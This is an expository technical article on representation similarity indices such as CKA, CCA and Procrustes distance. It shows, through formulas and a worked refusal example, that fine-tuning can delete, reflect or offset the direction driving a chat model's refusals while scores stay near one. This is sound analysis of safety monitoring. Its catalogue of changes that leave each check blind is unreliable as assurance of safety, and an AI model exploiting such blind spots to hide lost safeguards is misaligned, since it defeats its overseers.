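# Why representation similarity scores can miss decisive changes made by fine-tuning

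## What similarity indices measure when a model is fine-tuned

A representation similarity index is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that measures how similarly two neural networks respond internally to the same inputs. Researchers began using most of the common indices between 2017 and 2019 to compare networks they had trained separately. They now also use them to compare a language model before and after further training. The best-known index is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Several others come from canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older statistical method.

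A language model is a stack of layers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each position in the list is a neuron. The last layer's activations determine which token the model produces next. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Safety training is a kind of fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline harmful requests, and the share of these requests that it declines is its refusal rate. Later fine-tuning for another purpose adjusts the same weights that produce the refusals.

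Suppose a team fine-tunes a safety-trained chat model on company documents, then computes CKA between the old and new versions and gets 0.99 at every layer. The team wants to know whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Whether they can infer from the high score that its behavior hasn't changed depends on what CKA measures.

### The before-and-after protocol

The usual comparison runs as follows.

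1. The team chooses *n* prompts and runs both models on them.
2. It picks a token position, because a model computes activations for every token and the index needs one row per prompt. For a chat model a natural choice is the last token of the prompt, after which the answer begins.
3. It records the activations of one layer at that position. This gives a matrix *X* for the original model and a matrix *Y* for the fine-tuned one, each with *n* rows (prompts) and *p* columns (neurons). Each matrix is a representation.
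4. It centers both matrices by subtracting from every column its mean. Some researchers also divide each matrix by its overall size; Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, describe both steps as standard practice.
5. It computes the index from *X* and *Y*.
6. It repeats the procedure for the other layers, and sometimes for every pairing of an old layer with a new one.

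Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, followed this procedure with three text-encoding models, RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA. They fine-tuned each on twelve language-understanding tasks for up to 10,000 steps per task, then computed CKA on the tasks' validation examples. They measured at the classifier token, a special token whose final activations feed the part of the model that outputs the answer. In RoBERTa and ALBERT, the early layers stayed similar to those of the untuned model, but the later layers were largely dissimilar to any of its layers. So fine-tuning can lower CKA. But these were classification and multiple-choice tasks, and the new task relied on the token they measured. A chat model that still predicts the next token probably doesn't need to change its late layers as much, so a high score there is less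 surprising.

The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of index. If the team measures only on harmless prompts, neither matrix has a row for a prompt the model should refuse, so the score provides no direct information about refusals.

### The formulas

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA as an index for neural networks, building on earlier work on kernels. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are, and the linear kernel is simply the dot product of their activations. The matrix $XX^\top$ is therefore an *n*-by-*n* table of similarities between prompts according to the original model, and $YY^\top$ is the same table for the fine-tuned one. Linear CKA compares the two tables:

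$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

The symbol $\|\cdot\|_F$ denotes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator equals the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two tables, and the denominator scales the result to between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means the tables are identical up to a scaling factor. Kornblith and colleagues also tried a non-linear kernel and found similar results in most experiments, which is one reason later work mostly uses the linear version.

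CCA starts from the neurons. It finds a weighted sum of the neurons in *X* and a weighted sum of the neurons in *Y* that correlate as strongly as possible across the prompts, then a second pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on:

$$\rho_i=\max_{w_X^i,\,w_Y^i}\mathrm{corr}(Xw_X^i,\;Yw_Y^i),\qquad Xw_X^i\perp Xw_X^j,\quad Yw_Y^i\perp Yw_Y^j\quad\text{for } j<i$$

$$\bar\rho_{\mathrm{CCA}}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i$$

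Mean CCA compares the signals that weighted sums can extract from the two layers, and it counts each pair of signals equally.

That equal weight troubled the researchers who first applied the method to deep networks. Their remedy relies on principal components, the uncorrelated directions of a representation, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The first component is the direction of greatest variance, the second has the greatest variance among the directions that remain, and the last ones often carry almost none. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, keep only as many components as they need to explain 99 percent of the variance, on the ground that many low-variance directions are mostly noise. They then apply CCA to the reduced matrices $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$:

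$$\bar\rho_{\mathrm{SVCCA}}(X,Y)=\bar\rho_{\mathrm{CCA}}(\tilde X,\tilde Y)$$

SVCCA thus compares the high-variance parts of the two layers and averages their canonical correlations over the smaller number of retained components. To support the idea that a layer needs few directions, Raghu and colleagues restricted a 512-neuron layer of an image classifier to the 25 directions that their method ranked highest. Accuracy stayed nearly the same. This result is good evidence about average accuracy on a set of small images, but weaker evidence about a behavior that appears on only a few inputs.

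Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, addressed the same problem by weighting. They observed that many canonical correlations go on changing long after a network's performance has settled, and concluded that a plain mean typically understates how similar two networks are. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) is

$$\rho_{\mathrm{PW}}=\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j|\langle h_i,x_j\rangle|$$

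where $h_i=Xw_X^i$ is the *i*-th signal extracted from *X* and $x_j$ is the column of activations of neuron *j*. PWCCA compares the same pairs of signals as CCA but counts most heavily those that account for most of the original activations. The weights come from *X* alone, so the score can change if the two models swap places.

The orthogonal Procrustes distance takes a more direct route. It treats each representation as a cloud of *n* points, turns one cloud until it lies as close as possible to the other, and measures what remains:

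$$d^2(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\|XQ-Y\|_F^2=\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\,\|X^\top Y\|_*$$

Here *Q* ranges over rotations and reflections, and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. A distance of 0 is a perfect match. Ding and colleagues use the squared form above, which lies between 0 and 2 when both matrices have size 1. Other researchers take the square root. Many papers turn CKA and CCA into distances by subtracting them from 1, so readers have to check whether a higher number means more similarity or less.

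Kornblith and colleagues rewrote linear CKA in a form that makes its relation to CCA plain:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i,t_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2\;\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

The vector $u_i$ contains the prompts' scores on the *i*-th principal component of *X*, scaled to length 1, and $\lambda_i$ is proportional to the variance along that component. For the components of *Y*, $t_j$ and $\mu_j$ are the same two quantities. If every $\lambda$ and $\mu$ is set to 1 and the layers have equal width, the expression becomes the mean *squared* canonical correlation. In this sense, linear CKA is CCA with each component weighted by its variance. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, point out that as the first component's share of the variance approaches 1, CKA reflects only how closely the first components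 of the two representations align. They found such dominant components in image networks that were large relative to their training data.

All these indices summarize a whole layer in one number. A probe is a simple classifier, often linear, that researchers train on a representation to predict one chosen label, such as whether a prompt is harmful. High accuracy shows that the layer contains the information in readable form, but not that the model uses it. Probes and indices can agree. Kornblith and colleagues built an image network eight times deeper than their standard one and found by CKA that more than half of its layers closely resembled the last. Classifiers trained on each layer confirmed this, as their accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

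### Changes that leave the score the same

Each index is invariant to certain transformations, meaning that applying them to a representation does not change the score. The three kinds that matter most here are rotation (including reflection and reordering the neurons), uniform scaling (multiplying every activation by the same positive number), and invertible linear maps. The last group is much larger and includes maps that stretch one direction a thousandfold and shrink another, as long as no direction collapses to zero.

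| Index | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | same score | same score | score can change |
| Mean CCA | same score | same score | same score |
| SVCCA | same score | same score | same score only if the retained subspace stays the same |
| PWCCA | score can change | same score | score can change |
| Procrustes distance | same score | same score only after normalization | score can change |

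Unlike the other indices in the table, PWCCA is not invariant to rotation, because its weights depend on the individual neurons of *X* and a rotation mixes those neurons. Raghu and colleagues presented SVCCA as invariant to every invertible linear map, but Kornblith and colleagues later corrected this by adding the restriction shown in the table.

The designers wanted these invariances because they were comparing separately trained networks. Two networks that start from different random weights can learn much the same thing but store it in different neurons, so neuron 12 in one may not correspond to neuron 12 in the other. Morcos and colleagues say direct comparison fails because of this lack of alignment. The argument for also ignoring invertible linear maps is that the next layer can compensate for them. If such a map *A* changes a layer's activations from *X* to *XA*, and the next layer's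 weights change from *W* to $A^{-1}W$, the network's output stays the same.

Kornblith and colleagues accepted the algebra behind invariance to invertible linear transformations, but disagreed that a similarity index should have this property. They proved that when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, an index with this invariance gives the same score to all representations of full rank, whatever the networks have learned. For BERT base, an encoder with 768 neurons per layer, a CCA comparison on 500 sentences would therefore be uninformative. They also argued that the scale of different directions is meaningful, since networks trained from different starting points develop similar large principal components. They proposed that an index should be invariant only to rotation and uniform scaling, as linear CKA is.

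For their main test, they trained ten image networks of identical design from different starting points and, for each layer of one network, looked for the most similar layer in another. Linear CKA picked the corresponding layer 99.3 percent of the time, against 11.1 percent for PWCCA, 9.9 percent for SVCCA and 1.4 percent for mean CCA. On transformers, the architecture behind language models, all the indices did reasonably well. Linear CKA's result is impressive for matching layers, but an index does well on this test by disregarding differences between training runs. The team with the fine-tuned chat model needs nearly the opposite, because its two models share their ancestry, their neurons mostly still correspond, and the difference that matters may be small.

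### Scores and baselines

A CKA of 0.99 is not 99 percent of any quantity, and even the bottom of the scale is uncertain. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that unrelated random representations can receive high CKA scores when there are many neurons and few inputs. Each input's similarity with itself, on the diagonal of the similarity matrix, then outweighs the similarities between different inputs. A debiased estimator largely removes the effect, and Nguyen and colleagues use one that sets the diagonal to zero. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that ordinary CKA scores for randomly paired inputs rise with a layer's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions over which its variance spreads. The chance level against which to judge a score of 0.99 can therefore differ between layer 5 and layer 30.

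One way to find the chance level is to shuffle the rows of *Y* many times, so that each prompt in one model is paired with a random prompt in the other, and recompute the score each time. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses this procedure to build a calibrated score whose zero point reflects chance. This helps when comparing unrelated networks, but a model and its fine-tuned version will nearly always score far above chance, so the team learns little from that result.

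The team needs a baseline score from models it knows behave alike. Ding and colleagues took theirs from networks that differed only in their random starting point, and counted a difference as detectable only when it exceeded the difference between those networks. Phang and colleagues likewise compared two fine-tuning runs on the same task. For the chat model, a sensible baseline would come from other fine-tuned versions whose refusals the team has already tested and found intact. A score of 0.99 against the original would be a conspicuous drop if those versions score 0.999, but unremarkable if they score 0.97. Separately trained networks would be a poor baseline here because they differ from each other far more than a fine-tuned model usually differs from its original, so almost any fine-tuned model would pass.

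Calling a score "near one" is therefore an interpretation, since nobody has established a threshold for it. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024), which compares networks with neural recordings, found that the cutoff for a good score varied with the measure and the dataset. Low scores need the same caution. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can compute the same function while their linear CKA tends to zero, and duplicated features are enough to cause this.

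Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) observe in their survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, that if two models give different outputs on the same inputs, and the final output layer does not account for the whole difference, their representations must differ at some layer. A chat model that has stopped refusing will therefore normally have changed internally, but the definitions of similarity indices do not guarantee that the change will be large on a particular index.

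## Mathematical evidence: how a decisive change can leave the score near one

When a fine-tuned chat model stops refusing, its activations have normally changed at some layer. For simple changes, a short calculation gives the exact drop in each similarity index. The simplest such change is the loss of one principal component. Fine-tuning gives every prompt the same value along that component's direction and leaves the rest of the layer unchanged.

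### Deleting one component

Write the centered activations of the original model as

$$X=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top,\qquad \lambda_i=\sigma_i^2$$

Here $u_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are the prompt scores and variances from the component form of linear CKA, and $v_i$ is the direction of the *i*-th principal component. Deleting component *k* gives $Y=X-\sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$. The two models still share every other component, so in that formula $t_j$ equals $u_j$, and the product $\langle u_i,t_j\rangle^2$ is 1 when $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. The numerator is then the sum of $\lambda_i^2$ over the surviving components. The denominator is the square root of that sum times the square root of the full sum. Dividing gives

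$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\sqrt{1-\frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}$$

The matching result for Procrustes distance is easiest to state with the normalized Bures similarity (NBS):

$$\mathrm{NBS}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_*}{\sqrt{\|XX^\top\|_*\,\|YY^\top\|_*}}$$

This is the cosine of the angular Procrustes distance, the angle that remains between two representations after the best rotation. If both matrices have size 1, the squared Procrustes distance is $2-2\,\mathrm{NBS}$. NBS has the same form as CKA but uses the nuclear norm, which adds up singular values, where CKA uses the Frobenius norm, which adds up their squares. After the deletion, the singular values of $X^\top Y$ are the surviving $\lambda_i$, so

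$$\mathrm{NBS}(X,Y)=\sqrt{1-\frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_i\lambda_i}}$$

Both formulas contain only variances, and neither measures how strongly the later layers depend on component *k*. A component can therefore determine a behavior and still contribute almost nothing to the score.

Deleting a small component with variance $\lambda_k$ lowers CKA by about $\lambda_k^2/(2\sum\lambda_i^2)$ and NBS by about $\lambda_k/(2\sum\lambda_i)$. Halving the component's variance halves the drop in NBS but quarters the drop in CKA. The formulas also give the largest single deletion consistent with a given score. NBS falls to 0.99 when the deleted component holds 2 percent of the total variance, while CKA falls to 0.99 only when the component's variance reaches 14 percent of $\sqrt{\sum\lambda_i^2}$, which is roughly 14 percent of the largest variance when one component dominates.

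Nathan Cloos and colleagues proved a closely related result in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*. Instead of deleting the component, they replaced the scores on it with random noise of the same variance. With many samples the noise is almost uncorrelated with the other components, and they obtained

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx1-\frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},\qquad \mathrm{NBS}\approx1-\frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

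The noise keeps the total variance constant, so the denominators don't shrink and no square root appears. Replacing a small component with noise lowers the score about twice as much as deleting it, but the drop still grows quadratically with the component's variance for CKA and linearly for NBS. To check the approximation, Cloos and colleagues perturbed one component at a time in five sets of recordings from monkeys' brains, and the scores followed the predicted curves closely.

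*From Plato to Aristotle* gives another quadratic law, for CKA computed from the distances between inputs. When there are many inputs, adding a small random disturbance to those distances lowers CKA by about $\sigma^2/(2\varsigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the disturbance and $\varsigma$ is the overall spread of the distances. A disturbance of 5 percent of the spread lowers CKA by roughly 0.001.

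### A worked refusal example

Suppose a layer has four principal components with variances 100, 25, 4 and 1. Half of the test prompts are harmful and half are harmless. On the third component, every harmful prompt has the value +2 and every harmless one has −2, which gives the variance of 4. The other three components are unrelated to harm. The later layers produce a refusal when the third component is positive, so the original model refuses every harmful prompt and answers every harmless one.

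Now fine-tuning deletes the third component. All prompts sit at 0 on it, the later layers have nothing left with which to tell harmful from harmless, and their accuracy falls from 100 percent to chance. The variances add up to 130 and their squares to 10,642, so

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\sqrt{1-\frac{16}{10{,}642}}\approx0.9992,\qquad \mathrm{NBS}=\sqrt{1-\frac{4}{130}}\approx0.984$$

Cloos and colleagues use an angular Procrustes score, which divides the angle by 90 degrees and subtracts the result from 1. Here that score is about 0.89. It looks more alarming because the arccosine is very steep near 1 and stretches small differences there. The same conversion turns a CKA of 0.9992 into 0.975. Stretching makes a drop easier to notice but adds no information, and the team would still need a baseline score on the same scale.

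Even if fine-tuning deletes every component except the first, CKA is still 0.969, while NBS is 0.877. A larger first component makes CKA even less sensitive to the loss of refusals. If the first component's variance is 1,000 instead of 100, deleting the third component lowers CKA by about 0.000008 rather than 0.00075. Dominant first components like those Nguyen and colleagues found in image networks would have this effect.

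The mix of prompts also matters, because it determines the variance. If a fraction *q* of the prompts is harmful and the two groups sit a distance *g* apart on a component, the variance along it is $q(1-q)g^2$. In the example *g* is 4, so the variance falls from 4 with an even mix to 0.158 when only 1 percent of the prompts are harmful. Deleting the component then lowers CKA by about $1.2\times10^{-6}$, some 640 times less than with an even mix. The deletion leaves every prompt at the average value of −1.96, so the later layers classify all of them as harmless. The refusal rate drops to zero, although 99 percent of the prompts are still classified correctly.

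The formula also shows that testing only on harmful prompts does not solve the problem. When *q* is 1, all the prompts have the same value on the component, so its variance is zero and deleting it leaves CKA at exactly 1. The score can reflect a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts only if the test set includes both.

SVCCA does worse than CKA here. When 1 percent of the prompts are harmful, the two largest components hold 99.1 percent of the variance. Keeping only enough components to reach 99 percent therefore drops the refusal component before the comparison, and the score is exactly 1. The score is also 1 when half the prompts are harmful. In that case, the original layer needs three components to reach 99 percent and the altered layer needs two. SVCCA averages over the smaller number of components, two, and both match perfectly.

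The variances in this constructed example were chosen to make the point. The example proves that the score can be nearly perfect even when the model has lost all its refusals, but not that ordinary fine-tuning causes such a loss, or that real chat models keep their refusals in so few directions. The evidence on how many directions real models use comes from interventions on trained models.

### Equal weights in CCA

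CCA doesn't weight components by variance, so small components count as much as large ones. In the four-component example, three canonical correlations stay at 1 and the fourth falls to 0. Mean CCA is therefore 0.75, which shows the change much more clearly than CKA or NBS does.

The wider the layer, the less the mean CCA correlation falls when one direction is deleted. In a layer with 4,096 neurons, the other 4,095 correlations stay at 1, and the mean falls by 1/4,096, or about 0.0002. The drop is the same whether the deleted direction was the largest component or pure noise. Kornblith and colleagues object to CCA on similar grounds, because two networks that match only in their large components get the same score as two that match only in their small ones. Equal weighting is better than weighting by squared variance for detecting a small decisive direction, but that direction still accounts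 for only 1/4,096 of the score.

CCA also misses a change that CKA can detect at least slightly. Suppose fine-tuning shrinks the third component to a thousandth of its size, so that harmful prompts sit at +0.002 and harmless ones at −0.002. This is an invertible linear map, so every canonical correlation remains 1, and so does PWCCA, which is a weighted average of them. The model still refuses harmful prompts if the later layers use only the sign of the component, but it answers every prompt if those layers trigger refusal only at values above 1.

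The next layer could compensate by multiplying its weights by a thousand, but fine-tuning won't necessarily make that change. CCA on the shrunken layer is 1 either way.

### Offsets, reflections and later layers

Some changes have no effect on any of the indices, however large the change and however many prompts the team uses.

The first is a constant offset. If fine-tuning subtracts 3 from the third component of every prompt, harmful prompts move from +2 to −1 and harmless ones from −2 to −5. No prompt is above 0 any longer, so the model refuses nothing. But centering subtracts each column's mean, which removes the offset and makes the two centered matrices identical. A change to a layer's bias, the constant it adds to its activations, can produce this effect. The team can detect it by comparing the column means before centering the matrices.

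Linear CKA and Procrustes distance also ignore rotations and reflections. If fine-tuning reverses the sign of the third component, harmful prompts sit at −2 and harmless ones at +2. Unless the later layers change to match, the model answers every harmful prompt and refuses every harmless one. The dot products between prompts haven't changed, so linear CKA is 1. Procrustes distance is 0 because the best alignment undoes the reflection. This invariance is useful for comparing separately trained networks, because each network's later layers have learned to use its own arrangement of neurons, but after fine-tuning, the later layers may still depend on the old arrangement.

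Finally, a score doesn't measure changes after the layer where it is computed. If fine-tuning changes only the layers after the twentieth, the first twenty produce the same activations as before and score exactly 1. If it changes only the output matrix that turns the last activations into token probabilities, every layer scores 1, even if the model has stopped refusing. Similarly, a score computed only at the last token of the prompt can miss changes in the same layer's activations at earlier tokens, which later layers can carry forward to the answer.

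The table gives the scores for the four-component example with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts.

| Change | Effect on refusals | Linear CKA | NBS | Mean CCA | SVCCA, 99% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the third component | chance accuracy | 0.9992 | 0.984 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Shrink it to a thousandth | lost if refusal needs a value above 1 | 0.9992 | 0.985 | 1 | 1 |
| Subtract 3 from it for every prompt | the model refuses nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
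| Reverse its sign | refusals reversed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Change only later layers | could be any | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Agreement averaged over many readouts

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) explains what a high CKA score does guarantee. It examines how well two networks agree when someone tries to decode the same information from both.

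Their calculation starts with a target *z*, a list of one number per prompt. It could be +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, or any other labeling. A linear readout is a weighted sum of a layer's neurons. For each model they find the weights that best match the target, subject to a penalty on large weights:

$$w^*=\arg\max_w\;\frac1n z^\top Xw-\frac b2\|w\|^2=\frac{1}{bn}X^\top z$$

The signal that this readout produces is $Xw^*$, which is proportional to $XX^\top z$. The second model has its own best weights $v^*$ and its own signal $Yv^*$. The inner product of the two signals measures their agreement on that target. Harvey and colleagues then average this over random targets whose entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and normalize the result:

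$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\langle Xw^*,Yv^*\rangle}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\langle Xw^*,Xw^*\rangle\;\mathbb{E}\,\langle Yv^*,Yv^*\rangle}}=\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)$$

Linear CKA exactly equals the average agreement between the best readouts of two models, taken over every way of labeling the prompts, when the readouts are penalized for the size of their weights. If the penalty applies to the size of the output signal instead, the same calculation gives the mean squared canonical correlation. CKA and CCA average over the same targets but differ in how heavily they penalize reading a low-variance direction.

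An average can be high even when one of its terms is zero. In the refusal example, the target that separates harmful from harmless prompts lies along the third component. The original model produces a strong signal for this target and the altered model produces none, so their agreement on it is 0. But a target along component *i* contributes to the original model's average in proportion to $\lambda_i^2$, so this one makes up 16 parts in 10,642, or 0.15 percent. Most of the average comes from targets that follow the first component, whether or not they are useful.

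Instead of averaging over targets, the team can fix one in advance, as Harvey and colleagues suggest for comparisons that test a specific hypothesis. For the chat model, the obvious target is whether a prompt is harmful. This is more useful than looking at the worst target, for which Harvey and colleagues also derive a value. That value is the smallest eigenvalue of $\tfrac12(K_XK_Y+K_YK_X)$, where $K_X$ and $K_Y$ are the scaled similarity tables of the two models. After centering, no linear readout can produce a target that is the same for every prompt, so the worst-case value is 0 even when a model is compared with itself.

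Even with a fixed target, the calculation fits new weights to each model, while the later layers of a fine-tuned model may have kept their old weights. In the reflection example, a newly fitted readout reverses its sign and agrees perfectly with the original one, but the old readout gets every prompt wrong. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) states more generally that an index's invariances implicitly determine which family of readouts it compares. For example, a rotation-invariant index compares readouts that can be refitted to undo a rotation.

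Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, account for both problems when they compare language models before and after further training. They warn that linear CKA is not a direct proxy for linear separability (whether a linear readout can tell two classes apart) or for equivalence on a task, and they use it only to describe the overall shape of a representation. To test function, they train a probe on the original model's activations, freeze its weights and apply it to the other model. This tests one chosen target with an unchanged readout, so it would detect both the deletion and the reflection. It cannot show whether the model itself uses the direction the probe found.

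### Too few prompts

The formulas above describe the prompts the team measured. With too few prompts, both CCA and CKA can be high for reasons unrelated to the models.

The theorem of Kornblith and colleagues implies that CCA is always 1, and therefore uninformative, when a full-rank layer has at least as many neurons as there are prompts. This is because weighted sums of the neurons in either model can then reproduce any centered list of values. With 500 prompts and 4,096 neurons, CCA would be 1 even between a chat model and a matrix of random numbers.

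Having a few more prompts than neurons doesn't solve this. For two unrelated random representations with *p* neurons each, compared on *n* prompts, the expected mean squared canonical correlation is $p/(n-1)$. Bringing this chance level down to 0.1 for a layer of 4,096 neurons would take about 41,000 prompts. SVCCA needs fewer because it first reduces the number of directions, but the small components it discards may matter.

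Linear CKA is biased upward in a less extreme way. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for unrelated random matrices with *n* rows and with $p_1$ and $p_2$ columns:

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{p_1p_2}{\sqrt{\big(p_1^2+(n+1)p_1\big)\big(p_2^2+(n+1)p_2\big)}}$$

When both matrices have *p* columns, this simplifies to $p/(p+n+1)$. Two unrelated random representations with 4,096 neurons would score about 0.98 on 100 prompts, 0.89 on 500 and 0.29 on 10,000. Real layers usually have lower chance levels because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions, but the figures show why a score from a few hundred prompts is hard to interpret.

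Murphy and colleagues tested this by comparing a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random matrices of 10 to 250,000 columns. Uncorrected CKA rose with the number of columns, while the debiased version stayed near zero. They then compared image networks with recordings of people's brains and shuffled the recordings, so that each image was paired with the response to a different image. Shuffling left uncorrected CKA unchanged for magnetoencephalography recordings and lowered it only slightly for functional MRI. Debiased CKA was zero for both kinds of shuffled data. Someone who looked only at the uncorrected scores could have reported a strong match without evidence of one.

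In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) identify a second source of bias besides each input's similarity with itself. It arises when researchers can record only a sample of the neurons, as in a brain. A team with the model's weights can avoid it by recording all of them. Xiong and colleagues also prove that no estimator of CKA, or of the squared Procrustes distance, can be unbiased, meaning correct on average over repeated samples. Corrections reduce the bias but cannot eliminate it, and they often add random variation.

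They propose using the unnormalized distance between the two similarity tables, which does have an unbiased estimator. Its error shrinks as the two representations become more alike, which would be convenient for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version. Testing whether the distance is exactly zero requires more care, because the usual resampling method is unreliable there. The unbiased estimator corrects the chance level, but large components still dominate the distance. Deleting component *k* changes the squared distance in proportion to $\lambda_k^2$, as it does for CKA.

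### When high CKA implies high Procrustes similarity

Cloos and colleagues optimized artificial data for CKA and Procrustes similarity at once and found that a high Procrustes score forced a high CKA, but not the reverse. The team therefore can't compute only CKA and assume that Procrustes, the more sensitive index, would also be high. *Contravariance Theory*, by Dan Yamins and Aran Nayebi, concludes that the choice of index matters little when two networks without redundant parts solve a sufficiently hard task. But its main theorems connect agreement up to a linear map with agreement between individual neurons, not CKA with Procrustes distance.

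A bound from Harvey and colleagues shows when a high CKA does guarantee a high Procrustes similarity. Scale the two similarity tables so that each has a Frobenius norm of 1. The squared Frobenius distance between them is then $2-2\,\mathrm{CKA}$, and their bound leads to

$$1-\mathrm{NBS}(X,Y)\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac12\,R_\Delta\,\big(1-\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)\big)}$$

$R_\Delta$ is the participation ratio of the difference between the two tables. It measures how many directions the difference spreads over, and equals *m* when the difference spreads evenly over *m* directions. The bound is useful when $R_\Delta$ is small. In the refusal example, $R_\Delta$ is about 1.05, and a CKA of 0.9992 guarantees an NBS of at least 0.980, close to the true value of 0.984. As CKA approaches 1 with the number of directions held fixed, NBS must approach 1 too.

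When the difference spreads over many directions, CKA has to be extremely close to 1 before the bound is useful. With 1,000 directions, a CKA of 0.99 guarantees nothing, because the right-hand side is greater than 1. To guarantee an NBS of 0.99, CKA would have to be within $2\times10^{-7}$ of 1.

CKA and NBS can actually differ widely, so the problem isn't just a weakness of the bound. Take a layer of 4,096 neurons whose first component has a variance of 4,095, while each of the other 4,095 has a variance of 1. The small components together hold half of the total variance. If fine-tuning deletes them all, CKA is $\sqrt{4095/4096}$, or 0.9999, but NBS is only 0.71. So at the scores people usually report, a high CKA does not imply a high Procrustes similarity, as Cloos and colleagues found.

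The implication in the other direction, that a high NBS means a high CKA, also needs qualifying. Cloos and colleagues demonstrated it on one set of recordings from a monkey's frontal eye field. Harvey and colleagues prove a similar but general result, that a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average difference between the signals decoded from two models. But that difference isn't normalized as CKA is, and the normalization can matter. Suppose a layer has one component with a variance of 130 and 4,095 components with a variance of 1. Deleting the large component gives an NBS of 0.984, the same as in the refusal example, but CKA falls to 0.44.

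By the deletion formulas, CKA falls less than NBS when the deleted component's variance is below $\sum\lambda_i^2/\sum\lambda_i$, and more when it is above. This threshold is about 82 in the refusal example, so CKA is less sensitive than NBS to deleting any component except the first.

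## Controlled experiments: altering representations on purpose

A researcher who deliberately alters a representation knows what has changed and can measure both the damage and the similarity score. Researchers have done this with text encoders, image classifiers and recordings from monkeys' brains. Some removed information to see whether the score would fall, while others tried to lower the score without removing information.

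### Deleting components from BERT

Ding and colleagues say a similarity index should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and ignore changes that don't (specificity). To test sensitivity, they deleted the principal components of a 768-neuron layer in a BERT base model, starting with the smallest. As they went, they measured how well a linear probe could tell positive from negative sentences using the remaining components.

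Their baseline was the typical distance between two BERT models trained from different random seeds, the numbers that fix a network's starting weights. An alteration counted as detectable once it moved the representation further than that. With the last layer intact, the probe was right 80 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. As the deletions went on, the indices crossed their thresholds at very different points:

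| Index | Components deleted at detection | Components left, of 768 | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | about 346 | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | about 115 | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | about 23 | 63% |

By the time CKA crossed its threshold, the probe had lost 17 of its 30 points above chance. The variance formulas predict this insensitivity.

The experiment is strong evidence that CKA can miss a large loss of information that a probe can read from a real language encoder. It is weaker evidence about decisive directions, because accuracy fell gradually over hundreds of deletions, so the information about sentiment was not concentrated in one small component. This BERT model also was not trained to judge sentiment, so the deletions lowered a probe's accuracy but did not remove any behavior of the model.

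PWCCA detected the damage earliest but had poor specificity. Ding and colleagues compared five pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random seed, and expected corresponding layers to score as similar. PWCCA placed layer 7 of one model further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own network. CKA distinguished layer 7 of the second model from layers 4 and 10 of the first, while Procrustes distance distinguished layers only when they were four or five apart. An index that is highly sensitive to the seed will raise many false alarms in comparisons of separately trained models.

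### Choosing a stricter baseline

The detection points in the table depend on both the index and the baseline, and a between-seed baseline is lenient. A smaller deletion would count as detectable if the baseline came from fine-tuned copies that still refuse harmful requests, the stricter option suggested earlier for the chat model.

The 97 percent figure therefore doesn't apply to before-and-after comparisons, where CKA could detect a change sooner. The indices could also rank differently, because each has its own baseline.

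A stricter baseline still can't make CKA sensitive to the changes that matter for behavior. In the earlier four-component example, deleting the third component removes all refusals and lowers CKA by 0.00075. Suppose that harmless fine-tuning stretches the activations along the first component by 10 percent and changes nothing else. The refusals stay intact, but CKA falls by 0.00087. If the team's well-behaved copies differ from the original in this way, the copy that has lost its refusals will have a higher CKA score with the original than they do.

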